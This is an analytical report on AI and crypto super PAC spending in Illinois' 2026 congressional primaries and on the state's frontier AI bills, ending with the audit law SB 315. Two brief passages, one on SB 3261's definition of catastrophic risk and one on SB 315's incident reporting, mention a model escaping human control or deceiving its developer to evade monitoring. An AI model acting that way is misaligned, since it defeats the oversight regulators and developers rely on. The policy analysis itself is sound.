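Peters would have been the natural candidate for the group to support on policy alone. An extra $1 million would have more than tripled the outside spending in his favor. The group's plan to attack Jackson instead suggests that it cared more about beating Leading the Future's candidate than about electing a candidate who shared its views. It may also have concluded that Peters could not win, which would have been a sound judgment.

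Donna Miller would probably have gained the most. By March she was a leading contender supported by millions of dollars of advertising, so she was well placed to win voters who left Jackson. Peters would have gained some too, but he was competing for a smaller progressive vote. An AI safety group would then have been helping the same candidate as AIPAC's allies and helping to defeat the senator who had worked most on AI regulation.

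None of this would have changed the winner. Miller beat Jackson by 11.5 points without the ads.

### Bobby Rush's restored voice

Jackson's campaign released its own ad on March 9 that openly used AI. It featured Bobby Rush, who represented the neighboring 1st District for three decades until 2023 and had urged Jackson to try to reclaim his old seat. Rush opens the ad in a voice weakened by throat cancer: "Cancer damaged my vocal cords. It didn't take away my voice." He then switches to an AI-generated version of his voice from decades ago to explain why he believes in Jackson.

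The Chicago Sun-Times called the ad a "not so subtle nod of AI approval" for a candidate with AI industry support. The campaign said it had been working on the ad for months, starting before the super PAC got involved. That is plausible, because Rush was already using the technology for podcasts and broadcast interviews. The campaign also had a reason to want the ad regardless of who its outside supporters were, because Rush was a well-known ally whom voters could no longer easily hear.

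Jackson's campaign made the ad separately from Think Big's spending. Think Big had certified to the FEC that it was acting independently of the campaign.

It also avoided the usual objection that AI voices in politics put words in someone's mouth, because Rush agreed to it and viewers heard his real voice first. He told Politico that he understood the concerns about misuse but that the technology was "being used for the right reasons" here. In CBS News' *Democratic Senate candidates engage in last forum; Bobby Rush uses AI*, the forensic analyst Nick Barreiro called it "a really good use" of the technology and said that Rush's openness and approval gave it authenticity. He worried more about possible future uses, such as families licensing the voices of dead politicians for endorsements.

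### Why Jackson lost

The American Prospect said AIPAC's money was "enough to hold back" both Jackson and Peters. Affordable Chicago Now spent about three times as much on Miller as Think Big spent on Jackson. It also had an easier job, because it was introducing a candidate most voters didn't know, while nearly everyone already had an opinion of Jackson.

Polls from before the ads support this explanation. Jackson finished less than five points above his December share, while Miller rose by 31 points. Jackson seems to have had a loyal base of a fifth to a quarter of the electorate and to have struggled to expand it.

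His conviction probably had a lot to do with that. No major group seems to have paid to remind voters of it, but local news stories about his comeback regularly mentioned it. Many people who remembered him as their congressman would also have remembered why he left. Digital ads praising him could do little about that, and a super PAC whose donors also funded Trump was poorly placed to persuade Democratic voters.

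Some observers had expected the death of Jackson's father to help him, according to The American Prospect. It may have, since he gained a few points after December, but there was no public poll between the death and the vote to show when he gained them. The lack of polling also makes it impossible to separate the effect of Think Big's ads from that of the funeral coverage or the Rush endorsement, all of which reached voters in the last five weeks of the race.

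## The 8th District: Melissa Bean, backed by both industries

Think Big's other Illinois candidate, former congresswoman Melissa Bean, won her primary with 31.8% of the vote. She was the only Illinois candidate in a contested open race whom both the AI and crypto industries paid to promote. Think Big spent $1.14 million on her and Protect Progress about $557,000, but an AIPAC-linked group spent more than twice as much as the two combined.

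### Eight Democrats for Raja Krishnamoorthi's seat

The 8th District covers suburbs northwest and west of Chicago, from O'Hare airport out to Elgin. Bean took the seat from a Republican in 2004 and lost it in 2010 to Joe Walsh, a Tea Party conservative, by 291 votes. She then worked in finance, including at JPMorgan Chase and Mesirow Financial. By 2026 the redrawn district was solidly Democratic.

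Bean ran as a moderate. The Chicago Sun-Times' *Crowded primary for Krishnamoorthi's suburban House seat underscores Democrats' generational divide* (2026) quotes her as saying that voters wanted "a little more boring and a lot less drama". Her main opponent was Junaid Ahmed, a tech entrepreneur who had lost badly to Krishnamoorthi in the 2022 primary. Ahmed wanted to abolish ICE and end military aid to Israel, and Senators Bernie Sanders and Elizabeth Warren endorsed him.

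Six others ran, including Kevin Morrison, a progressive Cook County commissioner, and Dan Tully, a lawyer who had quit the Commerce Department to protest Trump's policies.

Bean and Ahmed were close in their own fundraising. Bean began the year with $1 million in the bank, Ahmed with more than $835,000, and Morrison with about $233,000. Outside money made the gap between Bean and Ahmed much larger.

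### Who paid to help Bean

The largest outside spender was Elect Chicago Women, one of the AIPAC-linked groups that hid their donors until after the vote. *Melissa Bean likely heading back to Congress after Illinois primary win* (McIntire and Altimari) reports that it spent $4 million, based on FEC filings available at the time of the primary. The table uses that article's figures except for Think Big, for which Molly White's Tech Influence Watch has a more exact total.

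| Group | Whose interests it represents | Spent for Bean | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Elect Chicago Women | AIPAC's allies | About $4 million | 60% |
| Think Big | AI industry | $1,138,421 | 17% |
| New Democrat Majority | Centrist Democrats | $935,000 | 14% |
| Protect Progress | Crypto industry | $557,000 | 8% |

The two industries supplied about $1.7 million, roughly a quarter of the total. Other counts don't change that share much. WBEZ's *Melissa Bean wins 8th Congressional District primary, moves to reclaim seat* (2026) puts the AIPAC-linked money at only $3.4 million, but the money from all super PACs at more than $7 million.

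Three progressive groups spent $164,000 supporting Ahmed, most of it from Justice Democrats, which recruits left-wing challengers. Outside groups spent about 40 times as much supporting Bean.

Both industries could have spent more. Five days before the vote, The American Prospect (2026) reported that crypto groups had pledged $1 million, but Protect Progress spent only a little over half of that. Think Big made nearly all of its purchases for Bean in mid-February, and when it bought more ads for Jackson in March, it made no comparable purchase for Bean. It may have decided that Jackson needed the help more.

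The crypto industry had an interest in the seat because Krishnamoorthi had voted for both of its major bills, and it could have lost a reliable vote in the House when he left.

### The national framework that AI donors wanted

Leading the Future, Think Big's parent, wants national AI rules to replace what Axios' *AI+ Government* called a "patchwork" of state regulation. Congress could do this through federal preemption, by overriding conflicting state laws or barring states from regulating a subject at all.

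Congress can use this power to set a floor, a minimum standard that states may exceed, or a ceiling, which stops states from going further. A floor does little for a company that wants to escape strict state laws, so the fight over AI is mostly about whether Congress should impose a ceiling and how demanding the accompanying federal rules should be.

The argument for a ceiling is that developers sell the same AI model across the country and can't easily build a different one for each state. If many states write their own testing and reporting rules, a developer has to follow all of them, and the strictest state may end up setting policy for everyone. In New York, super PACs tied to OpenAI investors ran an ad warning of a "chaotic patchwork of state rules that would crush innovation", according to Michigan Public's *An AI proxy war could reshape Congress* (2026).

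The cost of complying with many laws is a serious problem for small companies, but it is a weaker objection to laws aimed at frontier AI developers, which can afford lawyers in every state.

In an executive order on December 11, 2025, President Trump tried to limit state AI laws without waiting for Congress. He told the Justice Department to create a task force to challenge these laws in court, and the Commerce Department to identify the ones it considered too burdensome. He threatened to withhold some federal broadband money from states with laws on that list. He also asked his advisers to draft a national framework that would preempt state laws, with exceptions for subjects such as child safety.

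The order alone could not repeal a state law. A state could keep enforcing its law unless a court struck it down or Congress overrode it, though the threat of a lawsuit or lost funding might make its legislators more cautious.

In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a moratorium on state AI laws from a budget bill, and in December supporters failed to get federal preemption of such laws into the annual defense bill. Congress still had not passed preemption when Illinois voted in March 2026, and the two AI networks were still fighting over it in June. Illinois legislators were meanwhile considering their own AI bills. The industry needed more allies in Congress, and an open seat in a safe Democratic district gave it a good chance to gain one.

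### The case against preemption

The main opponent of the industry's version of preemption was the Public First network. It also supports federal AI regulation, but it doesn't want federal rules to override state laws until they are strong enough to stand on their own, according to The New Republic's *The AI Industry Is Spending an Insane Amount*.

The disagreement is about the order in which Congress acts. If it blocks state laws first and promises national standards later, developers may face no binding rules in the meantime and will have less reason to accept strict ones. The states lose less if Congress writes strong standards before overriding their laws. The word "framework" obscures this disagreement because it can describe either approach.

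Preemption was not prominent in the 8th District race, where Ahmed concentrated on Bean's donors. "Nobody is going to give you a million dollars for free," he said in an interview for *Democratic candidates vie for Krishnamoorthi's seat in US House of Representatives* (Schulte, 2026). He argued that large donors would leave her "beholden to them". That message was simpler for voters than an argument over federal and state authority, but it meant Bean had little need to explain her views on AI law.

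### What Bean had said about AI

Bean said very little about AI. She described it on her website as a "powerful tool" and did not respond when WBEZ asked about Think Big's spending. Her answers in the Daily Herald's *Melissa L. Bean*, a candidate questionnaire, covered the economy, foreign policy, immigration and health care. None of the questions asked about AI, and she didn't mention it.

After Bean won, Leading the Future strategist Josh Vlasto said she recognized the need to work toward "a national regulatory framework on AI". He said the framework should create jobs, keep the country ahead of China, and protect children and other users, CBS News reported. He also praised leaders who would "prioritize innovation over doomerism".

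Vlasto did not say that Bean had agreed to override state laws, and she doesn't seem to have taken a public position on doing so. Public First could accept most of the framework he described. Vlasto's group may have learned more from Bean in private, or it may have judged from her business background that she would be sympathetic.

Her record on banking may also help explain the industries' support. After the 2008 financial crisis, Congress was writing the Dodd-Frank Act, which created the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau. Bean proposed an amendment that would have given federal bank regulators much wider power to override state consumer protection laws. The American Prospect reported that she eventually got compromise language into the bill, and that critics thought it made the law materially worse.

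The dispute over bank rules 16 years ago was much like the one over AI. Banks preferred national rules, while supporters of tougher consumer protection wanted states to be able to go further. Bean supported national rules. Her position then is more relevant to how she will vote on AI than anything she said about AI in the campaign, though it doesn't settle the question.

### The ads and Bean's voting record

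Bean's advertising emphasized health care. In one ad, she cited her vote for the Affordable Care Act, President Obama's 2010 health insurance law, and said she lost reelection because of it. She said she wanted to return to Congress as Republicans "rip away health care". Her campaign also called her an "architect of Obamacare" in mailers and "instrumental" to the law's passage in a television ad.

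Think Big promoted her in similar terms. According to The New Republic, the group's ads claimed that she had challenged Wall Street banks, championed the consumer bureau and fought to expand access to health care.

The claims about health care have a solid basis. Bean voted for the law while representing a competitive district, and she lost her seat by 291 votes, so that vote could easily have caused her defeat. But "architect" is a stretch, because she was still undecided late in the debate and said she wanted "more cost-containment measures" before she supported the bill.

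The claims about Wall Street are much harder to defend. The American Prospect reported that Bean was a leader of the New Democrats' financial services task force and that bank lobbyists' objections would show up in her talking points. Her preemption amendment would have weakened the consumer bureau by leaving more authority with regulators friendlier to banks, yet an ad presented her as the bureau's champion.

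Critics also pointed to immigration. Bean promised in a 2026 mailer to get ICE out of local communities, but between 2005 and 2009 she had voted to give the agency $26.19 billion. That total presumably adds up several years of ordinary government funding, so her opposition at the time to any amnesty for undocumented immigrants is better evidence that she has since moved left.

Usamah Andrabi of Justice Democrats accused AIPAC, AI and crypto groups of spending millions on Bean to "prop her up and whitewash her legacy". Adam Green, whose Progressive Change Campaign Committee supports anti-corporate candidates, complained more broadly that corporate money was making the candidates it backed look like "fearless progressives".

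Bean was open about being a moderate. She campaigned on pragmatism, and news stories routinely described her as the most moderate major candidate. Some of her old votes also made more sense in the district she then represented, which George W. Bush carried by 12 points in 2004. But many people who saw the ads probably read little about the race. Andrabi argued that the groups were taking advantage of the area's limited local news coverage. He contrasted Schaumburg, in the 8th District, with Evanston, in the 9th, which he said had about three papers of its own.

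### Whether the groups helped Bean win or joined a likely winner

Bean received 21,301 of the 66,933 votes, according to Ballotpedia's *Illinois' 8th Congressional District election, 2026 (March 17 Democratic primary)*. She beat Ahmed by about 3,400.

Bean's own campaign released the best available poll from before the outside spending began. The poll dates from August 2025, before she formally entered the race, and found 68% of voters undecided. The third column below excludes those voters. All figures are percentages.

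| Candidate | August 2025 | August 2025, decided voters only | Primary result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Melissa Bean | 10 | 31 | 31.8 |
| Junaid Ahmed | 8 | 25 | 26.7 |
| Kevin Morrison | 5 | 16 | About 9 |
| Dan Tully | 3 | 9 | 12.7 |

Bean's campaign called her the "clear front-runner". Miller (2025), in *Some bold polling claims*, found this funny because a former member of Congress led Ahmed by only two points in a poll with a margin of error of 4.9 points. Her support doubled to 20% when the pollster told voters each candidate's job and hometown. It rose to 31% after what the campaign called "simulated communication", which it did not explain.

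Decided voters in the August poll split between Bean and Ahmed almost exactly as the whole electorate did in March, whereas in the 2nd District Donna Miller's share of decided voters rose from 16% to 40%. This is only weak evidence that millions of dollars in advertising did little to change the 8th District race. The poll's margin of error implies a sample of about 400, of whom only about 130 had a preference, so the close match could easily be luck. Bean also had to win over nearly a third of the undecided voters to keep the same share, which could have taken a lot of advertising.

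White argued in *90% of crypto's Illinois primary spending failed to achieve its objective* that crypto groups had won in Illinois only where the outcome was already highly likely, and she counted Bean's race as one of those. Bean had held the seat before and had the most money in the bank. Senator Tammy Duckworth and former House Speaker Nancy Pelosi endorsed her, and several candidates to her left were splitting the progressive vote. WBEZ called her an "early front-runner".

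"Highly likely" still seems too strong. Bean's own poll gave her only a two-point lead, and Cook Political Report's *Illinois IL-08 House 2026* described her as "locked in a fierce fight". The New Republic took the opposite view from White, saying the money helped Bean win because her rivals could not match it in broadcast advertising.

Both could be partly right. Outside groups spent about $310 for every vote Bean received, and a lead of 3,400 votes would not have required a large effect. But most of that money came from Elect Chicago Women, which had started advertising in January, weeks before Think Big. The two tech industries probably helped a candidate who was already somewhat ahead. Their quarter of the spending could have changed the result only if the race would otherwise have been very close.

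*Bean claims victory in bid to return to Congress and succeed Krishnamoorthi* (Peterson and McCoppin, 2026) reported on election night that Bean had also won the general election. Her win is little evidence of the super PACs' influence, since the district was safe for any Democratic nominee.

### Nikki Budzinski in the 13th District

The crypto industry's support for Representative Nikki Budzinski is a much clearer case of backing a likely winner. She was the incumbent in the 13th District, which includes Champaign and part of the Springfield area. She had raised $2.46 million, almost 24 times as much as her only primary opponent, Dylan Blaha, according to Tech Influence Watch.

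That tracker listed Protect Progress's spending for her as $83,860. A later version of Tech Influence Watch lists $41,930, exactly half. The first figure may count one purchase twice, or the later one may omit the second of two equal purchases. Either is possible, since Fairshake bought two mailings at the same price against Robert Peters. Even the higher figure was small compared with what Budzinski had raised herself.

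Fairshake had already spent $582,374 supporting her in the 2024 cycle, according to Follow the Crypto's *Illinois House District 13 election*. This time she also received $28,000 in direct contributions from Coinbase, Andreessen Horowitz, the prediction market Kalshi and one other company, or their executives.

Protect Progress probably wanted to keep a good relationship with a member of Congress and show others that the industry supports its allies, since it could hardly have expected to change the result. The spending also gave the network an easy win alongside its expensive losses.

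Rep. Nikki Budzinski was an awkward beneficiary. In January she had discussed ways to limit dark money with the president of End Citizens United, according to her office's *Budzinski and End Citizens United President Discuss Anti-Corruption Reforms* (2026). She could not stop Protect Progress from running ads for her, but she could have declined the direct contributions. She easily won reelection in November.

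## AI companies and the Illinois AI bills of spring 2026

While AI super PACs were advertising in the congressional races, OpenAI and Anthropic were lobbying state legislators in Springfield over how Illinois should regulate AI. In April they disagreed over a bill that would have protected AI developers from most lawsuits after a disaster. OpenAI had testified for it, and Anthropic opposed it. By mid-May both supported a different bill, SB 315, which passed with only five votes against. Governor Pritzker signed it in July 2026. The law will require the largest AI developers to hire an independent auditor every year.

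### The competing bills of February

In February, Illinois legislators filed several bills on frontier AI, meaning the most capable models. State Senator Mary Edly-Allen, a Libertyville Democrat, introduced SB 3312 on February 3, six weeks before the primary. According to the synopsis in the Illinois General Assembly's *SB3312* (2026), the bill would have required the largest developers to publish a plan for managing catastrophic risks and report safety incidents to the state's emergency management agency. It would also have created a consortium to build a public cloud computing service.

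The next day Senator Bill Cunningham, a Chicago Democrat, filed SB 3444, which dealt mainly with who could be sued after an AI disaster. Edly-Allen also sponsored SB 3261, the Senate version of HB 4705 by Representative Daniel Didech of Buffalo Grove. Both bills combined rules for frontier models with duties to protect children who use chatbots.

Didech had been working on this for at least a year. His earlier bill, the *Artificial Intelligence Safety and Security Protocol Act* (2025), already required developers to hire an outside auditor every year and publish a risk assessment at least every 90 days. So the audit requirement that became the main dispute over SB 315 dates from well before the 2026 negotiations.

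### The liability shield in SB 3444

SB 3444, the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Act* (2026), applied to "critical harms", which it defined as the death or serious injury of at least 100 people, or at least $1 billion in property damage, caused or materially enabled by a frontier model. The harm had to come either from a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, or from the model acting without meaningful human intervention in a way that would be a crime if a person did it.

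A developer would not have been liable for such a disaster if it met three conditions:

- It did not cause the harm intentionally or recklessly.
- Before releasing the model, it published a safety and security protocol and followed it.
- When it released the model, it published a report summarizing its risk assessments and what it had done about the risks.

A developer could skip both documents if it didn't reasonably foresee a material difference between the new model and one it had already evaluated. A developer with a similar protocol could also qualify by agreeing to follow the European Union's safety requirements or by giving a US government agency access to its models for testing. Developers could redact trade secrets from what they published.

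The shield in SB 3444 would mainly have blocked lawsuits for negligence, the failure to take reasonable care. If a company should have noticed that its model could help someone make a weapon but didn't, the victims could ordinarily argue negligence. Under the bill, they would have had to show at least recklessness, which is harder to prove because it generally means ignoring a known, serious risk.

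Because the threshold limited the shield to the largest disasters, a developer whose carelessness led to 110 deaths might have avoided negligence suits that it could still have faced had 90 people died.

Two legal scholars sharply criticized SB 3444. Anat Lior, a law professor at Drexel University, said in *Illinois is OpenAI and Anthropic's latest battleground* (Munis, 2026) that the law on highly dangerous activities usually ignores a company's state of mind, and that the bill was "setting the bar very low". Gabriel Weil of Touro University, who has worked on bills that would increase AI developers' liability, called its approach "pretty indefensible". PPC Land (2026), a marketing news site, contrasted the bill with the laws on oil spills and nuclear accidents, which hold companies responsible regardless of intent.

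The public probably agreed with the critics, though the evidence is thin. Scott Wisor, policy director of the AI safety group Secure AI, said 90% of Illinoisans in the group's poll opposed exempting AI companies from liability. The question, as he described it, left out what a company would have to do to qualify for the exemption.

### Why OpenAI backed the shield and Anthropic opposed it

OpenAI argued for SB 3444 mostly on the grounds that the rules should be the same everywhere. In testimony quoted by Quartz (2026), Caitlin Niedermeyer of OpenAI warned against "a patchwork of inconsistent state requirements," called for a federal framework, and said state laws could help if they moved toward harmony with federal rules. SB 3444 fit that argument because it accepted compliance with a similar law in another state and would have stopped applying once the federal government adopted overlapping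 requirements.

An OpenAI spokesperson also said the company supported approaches like this one because they reduced the risk of serious harm while letting people and businesses in Illinois use the technology.

Under the bill, Illinois would have given up negligence suits over the worst disasters and received little in return. According to the findings in the rival SB 3261, the major developers were already publishing safety frameworks voluntarily, although not all of them gave enough detail. The trade can still be defended, since a developer would have had to publish its safety practices and follow them to get the protection.

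Anthropic made its opposition public in mid-April. Cesar Fernandez, who runs its state and local government relations, told Munis that a good transparency law should hold companies accountable and not give them a "get-out-of-jail-free card against all liability". That overstates the bill's protection, because developers would still have been liable for intentional and reckless harm and for smaller disasters. But Fernandez was right that the bill would have removed much of the legal risk that gives companies a financial reason to be careful.

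Cunningham told Politico in April that the final bill was "highly unlikely" to include sweeping liability relief, and that Illinois would keep holding corporations responsible for negligence. A reader of Capitol Fax later suggested that the national tech press had misunderstood a normal tactic, in which a sponsor files a bill with one side's ideal language to leave room for negotiation. Cunningham's quick retreat fits that explanation, though he doesn't seem to have described his plan that way.

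### OpenAI's retreat

In the week of May 11, Niedermeyer told the Illinois Senate in writing that "we do not support the liability safe harbor", according to a Transformer report quoted on Capitol Fax (Miller, 2026, *It's just a bill*). She said OpenAI had supported SB 3444 because the bill contributed to a coordinated approach to AI safety. She wrote that some people had mistaken the company's silence on the safe harbor for an endorsement.

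This explanation is hard to accept in full, because the shield was the central provision of SB 3444. The bill set no fines and required no developer to publish anything. A developer would have earned the shield by publishing the protocol and the report, and one that ignored the bill would have lost only that protection. Without the shield, the safety provisions OpenAI said it valued would have had almost no force.

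Still, the testimony journalists quoted in April was about consistency between states and the federal government, and OpenAI may have cared more about that than about liability. OpenAI also lost little by retreating, since the bill's sponsor had already said the provision probably wouldn't stay in the bill.

SB 3444 never got a vote. The Senate extended the bill's deadline four times, then sent it back to the Assignments Committee on May 22 (Illinois General Assembly, *SB3444*, 2026). SB 3312 went back the same day.

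### The rival bill and its duties to children

SB 3261 and HB 4705, the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Public Safety and Child Protection Transparency Act*, covered two kinds of companies. One kind, large frontier developers with at least $500 million in annual revenue, would have had to publish and follow a plan for catastrophic risks. The bills defined these as risks that a single incident would kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or do more than $1 billion in damage. The incident had to involve a model that gave expert-level help with a weapon of mass destruction, committed a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or escaped human control.

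The second group was large chatbot providers. The bill applied to providers with at least $25 million in revenue and a chatbot that had at least a million monthly users and that minors were likely to use. A provider would have had to assess whether its chatbot might push a child toward self-harm or cause severe emotional distress, publish what it was doing about the risk, and tell the attorney general within 15 days of discovering that a child had died or been injured as a result.

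The bill also set a safety standard, which SB 3444 did not. A large frontier developer could not use or release a model if doing so would pose an "unreasonable catastrophic risk". The attorney general could seek up to $1 million for each violation by a frontier developer and $50,000 for each violation by a chatbot provider.

The bill let the attorney general seek penalties from companies that broke its rules, but it did not require them to compensate an injured child or the child's family, who would still have had to sue under existing law. Munis reported that developers "would be held liable" if their models injured a child or caused severe emotional distress, which goes further than the bill's text.

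Anthropic supported both versions of this bill, including HB 4705, which was stricter than the law Illinois eventually passed. This suggests that not all AI companies wanted as little regulation as possible.

### How negotiation produced SB 315

In April a Senate subcommittee heard nearly 11 hours of testimony on dozens of AI bills. Legislators were also negotiating privately with the industry. *Behind the scenes of Illinois’ AI regulatory negotiations* (Moore, 2026) reported that OpenAI and Anthropic both took part in these talks and had hired lobbyists in Springfield.

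The result was an eight-bill package that Senate Democrats announced on May 13. Its main bill on frontier AI, SB 315, took its number from an older bill. According to LegiScan's *IL SB0315* (2026), a senator filed the older bill in January 2025, and it had been in the Assignments Committee since that April. On May 11, 2026, Edly-Allen filed an amendment that replaced its entire text. Legislatures often reuse old bills this way when little time remains, and this session was due to end on May 31.

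SB 315 seems to combine Edly-Allen's two bills, SB 3261 and SB 3312, although Transformer reported that it was first introduced in February as SB 3261. It had SB 3312's title and, like that bill, directed incident reports to the emergency management agency. Its definition of catastrophic risk and its audits matched those in SB 3261, but it left out that bill's duties to children.

Edly-Allen told Moore that she switched to SB 315 because of "recommendations and red lines" that emerged in the negotiations. Moore did not attribute the red lines to anyone, and none of the participants seems to have claimed them publicly. The companies' known positions give some clues:

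- Anthropic probably did not insist on dropping the child-safety duties, because it supported HB 4705 with those duties in it.
- OpenAI is a more plausible candidate. It wanted Illinois to match California and New York, whose frontier laws concentrate on catastrophic risks. But it doesn't seem to have objected publicly to the child-safety duties.
- Trade groups objected mainly to the audits. If removing them was a red line, the senators ignored it.

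A red line could have come from an AI company, the governor's office, a state agency or legislative leaders.

### What the negotiators dropped, kept and added

The table compares SB 3261 and its matching House bill with the first version of SB 315 (Illinois General Assembly, *Amendment to Senate Bill 315*, 2026) and with the final law (Illinois General Assembly, *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*).

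| Provision | SB 3261 and HB 4705 | SB 315 on May 11 | SB 315 as enacted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Child safety | Protection plans and incident reports for large chatbots | None | None |
| Ban on releasing unreasonably risky models | Yes | No | No |
| Deadline for reporting a critical safety incident | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours |
| Theft of a model that injures nobody | Company must report it | No report required | No report required |
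| Annual outside audits | From 2027 | From 2027 | From 2028 |
| State access to the audit report | Attorney general may see all of it | Company may redact only what federal law requires | Company may also redact trade secrets and security details |
| Maximum penalty for a large frontier developer | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |
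| Lawsuits by victims | No provision | Preserves existing rights | Preserves existing rights but creates no new ones |
| Annual registration and fees | None | None | From 2027 |

Losing the ban on unreasonably risky models may matter more than losing the child-safety duties. SB 3261 would have let the state argue that a developer's precautions were too weak. SB 315 instead requires a developer to write, publish and follow its own framework. The state can fine a developer for breaking its promises or making materially false statements about its risks, but the law sets no minimum standard for what the developer must promise.

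Developers must report incidents five times as fast, but fewer events count, which offsets some of the gain. SB 3261 covered any theft of a model's weights, the numbers that determine how it behaves. The final law covers a theft only if it results in death or bodily injury. If a foreign government stole a frontier model and nobody was hurt, the developer would not have to tell Illinois. The law treats a loss of control over a model in much the same way, but it also covers a model that deceives its developer to escape monitoring, if that shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe.

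SB 3261 would also have let the attorney general update the definition of a frontier model as the technology changed. All versions start with the same threshold of more than 10^26 computing operations in training. In the final law, only the legislature can change that number, although the emergency management agency can recommend a change. If developers learn to build dangerous models with less computing power, the law could fail to cover those models.

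The final law kept several protections. Developers must send the state regular summaries of the catastrophic risks from models they use internally, and they must give employees an anonymous way to raise safety concerns. The final law is very different from SB 3444 on liability. It creates no new right to sue over violations of the act, but it does not change existing rights, so victims of an AI disaster can still try to prove negligence.

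### The fight over audits

The Illinois audit requirement went further than the laws in California and New York. According to MultiState's *State AI Safety Laws Expand as Illinois Adopts Third-Party Oversight*, advocates had pushed for audits in both earlier laws without success. Transformer reported that New York's bill originally required audits, but that legislators removed the requirement because of industry opposition.

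Two trade groups led the opposition. Jeremy Kudon of the American Innovators Network, a coalition of startups and small AI companies, called the audits an "expensive requirement" for firms with few or no lawyers. He also argued that Illinois was departing from the principle of three states following the same framework (Schweikert, 2026, *Bill regulating powerful AI models advances*). TechNet, which represents technology executives, complained that private auditors would have to make "highly subjective determinations" without national standards or certifications.

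Kudon's point about cost was weak, because the audits apply only to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. He replied that successful AI companies might soon pass that level. Some will, but companies with that much revenue can afford legal help.

He had a somewhat better argument about the definition of a frontier model, which he feared would cover small firms that adapt large open models. The law counts the computing power used in a model's original training as well as in later modifications, so it isn't entirely clear whether these firms are covered. At worst, they would have to file shorter reports and disclose serious incidents, but they would not need an audit.

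TechNet's objection was stronger. Financial auditors can apply detailed accounting rules, but no comparable rules exist for judging whether an AI developer has managed catastrophic risk. SB 315 reduces this problem by having auditors check mainly whether a company complied with the law and its own framework, rather than whether its models are safe. Checking compliance may still require judgment if the framework is vague.

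The first version of the bill barely specified who could conduct the audits. Senate Republican leader John Curran said in committee on May 13 that nothing in it would stop "my next-door neighbor from being a third-party auditor". Amendments the following week addressed his objection by requiring auditors to have demonstrated competence and access to people with technical expertise in frontier model safety. The auditor and the developer may not have a financial interest in each other, and the auditor's payment can't depend on the findings.

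Didech said legislators kept the audits because small specialist firms and large international accounting firms could already do them (Schweikert, 2026, *Illinois Lawmakers Pass Landmark AI Accountability Bill*). He may have overestimated the firms' readiness, which is one argument for waiting until 2028.

### The "patchwork" argument and the rest of the package

At the hearings, industry representatives urged Illinois to wait for Congress. They argued that separate state laws would create a "patchwork," as OpenAI had argued in support of SB 3444.

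*Senate Democrats introduce bills to regulate artificial intelligence* (Schweikert, 2026) quotes Cunningham as saying that "not much is happening at all in Washington". He said that Illinois, California and New York together covered about 40% of the country's AI market, and that they could set a national standard without Congress if they adopted similar laws. Ann O'Leary, OpenAI's vice president of global policy, accepted this reasoning in May, telling Moore that OpenAI ultimately wanted national standards but that the three states were helping to create "a de facto nationwide approach".

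That argument works for most of SB 315. The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) found that the bill closely follows the definitions and structure of the California and New York laws. The audits are the main exception, but they need not create conflicting duties, since a developer can hire an auditor for Illinois without breaking any rule in California.

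The patchwork objection applied less clearly to the other seven bills, which dealt with narrower problems:

| Bill | Sponsor | Main provisions | Executive Committee vote |
|---|---|---|---|
| SB 316 | Laura Ellman | Chatbots for social or emotional use must respond safely to talk of suicide and tell users they are automated | Unanimous |
| SB 317 | Rachel Ventura | Companies must disclose that a customer service chatbot is automated | Unanimous |
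| SB 318 | Steve Stadelman | Bans the use of bots to buy event tickets in bulk | Unanimous |
| SB 340 | Laura Murphy | Lets consumers opt out of the sale of their data and its use in personalized ads | Along party lines |
| SB 343 | Graciela Guzmán | Bans landlords from coordinating rents through software | Along party lines |
| SB 415 | Karina Villa | Restricts facial recognition on school cameras | Unanimous |
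| SB 416 | Robert Martwick | Bars teachers from using AI to assign grades | Unanimous |

SB 316 covers part of what SB 315 left out. It would require companies to stop their chatbots from encouraging self-harm and to direct users in distress to crisis hotlines. It would also bar chatbots directed toward minors from generating sexually explicit material. As Schweikert described it, the bill concerns how chatbots behave, and she did not mention anything like the published child protection plans and incident reports in HB 4705.

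The party-line votes suggest that data privacy and rents divided legislators more than catastrophic AI risk did. An Illinois realtors' group testified against SB 343 because the bill put liability on landlords instead of the software companies. Republicans worried that SB 415's limits on facial recognition would make schools less safe, but they voted to send the bill to the floor after Villa promised to clarify whom it covered and what schools should do with existing contracts and data.

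### The votes and the dates

SB 315 went from its new text to final passage in 16 days. The Senate passed it 52 to 5 on May 21, and the House passed it 110 to 0 on May 27. Curran signed on as a chief co-sponsor that day.

Pritzker said the same evening that he looked forward to signing the bill, and he signed it in July. At the ceremony, Didech compared AI to cars, electricity and air travel, the Daily Herald reported. He said that in each case the government had built safeguards instead of banning the technology or leaving it alone. Illinois was the third state with a law of this general type, but the first to include audits. The Illinois Senate Democrats called the law the first of its kind in the country.

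Its main duties start at different times:

- **January 1, 2027:** The law takes effect. Large frontier developers must register with the state, disclose their major owners and share the cost of running the program. The whistleblower protections also start. The text gives no later date for incident reports, so the 72-hour deadline should apply from this date too.
- **January 1, 2028:** Large frontier developers must have a published framework and begin annual audits. A company that becomes a large frontier developer later has 90 days before its audit duty starts.
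- **January 1, 2029:** The emergency management agency's first annual report on safety incidents is due.

After each audit, the company has 30 days to publish a summary and a redacted copy of the report.

### Whether the industry weakened the law

The criticism that AI companies lobbied to weaken regulation in Illinois is reasonable, but it fits some companies and clauses much better than others. OpenAI supported a bill that would have reduced developers' legal responsibility. Anthropic opposed it and backed a bill stricter than the one that passed. The trade groups tried to keep audits out of SB 315 but failed.

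The bill softened most clearly between May 11 and May 21, when amendments delayed both the framework and the audits by a year. The amendments also let developers withhold trade secrets from the state's copy of the audit report and set strict conditions on how auditors handle sensitive material. Auditors now have to describe "material deviations" from the law; under the first version, they would have had to describe any noncompliance they identified. The amendments also added the clause against new private lawsuits.

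Schweikert reported that these amendments reflected requests from Anthropic, Secure AI, the emergency management agency and Senate Republicans, but she did not say who had asked for which change. The redactions helped developers, including Anthropic. The delay helped them too, but it also gave auditors time to prepare, which a safety group might have wanted. The tougher standards for auditors strengthened the law. It would be unfair to attribute every concession to Anthropic, or to treat its support for regulation as proof that it asked for none.

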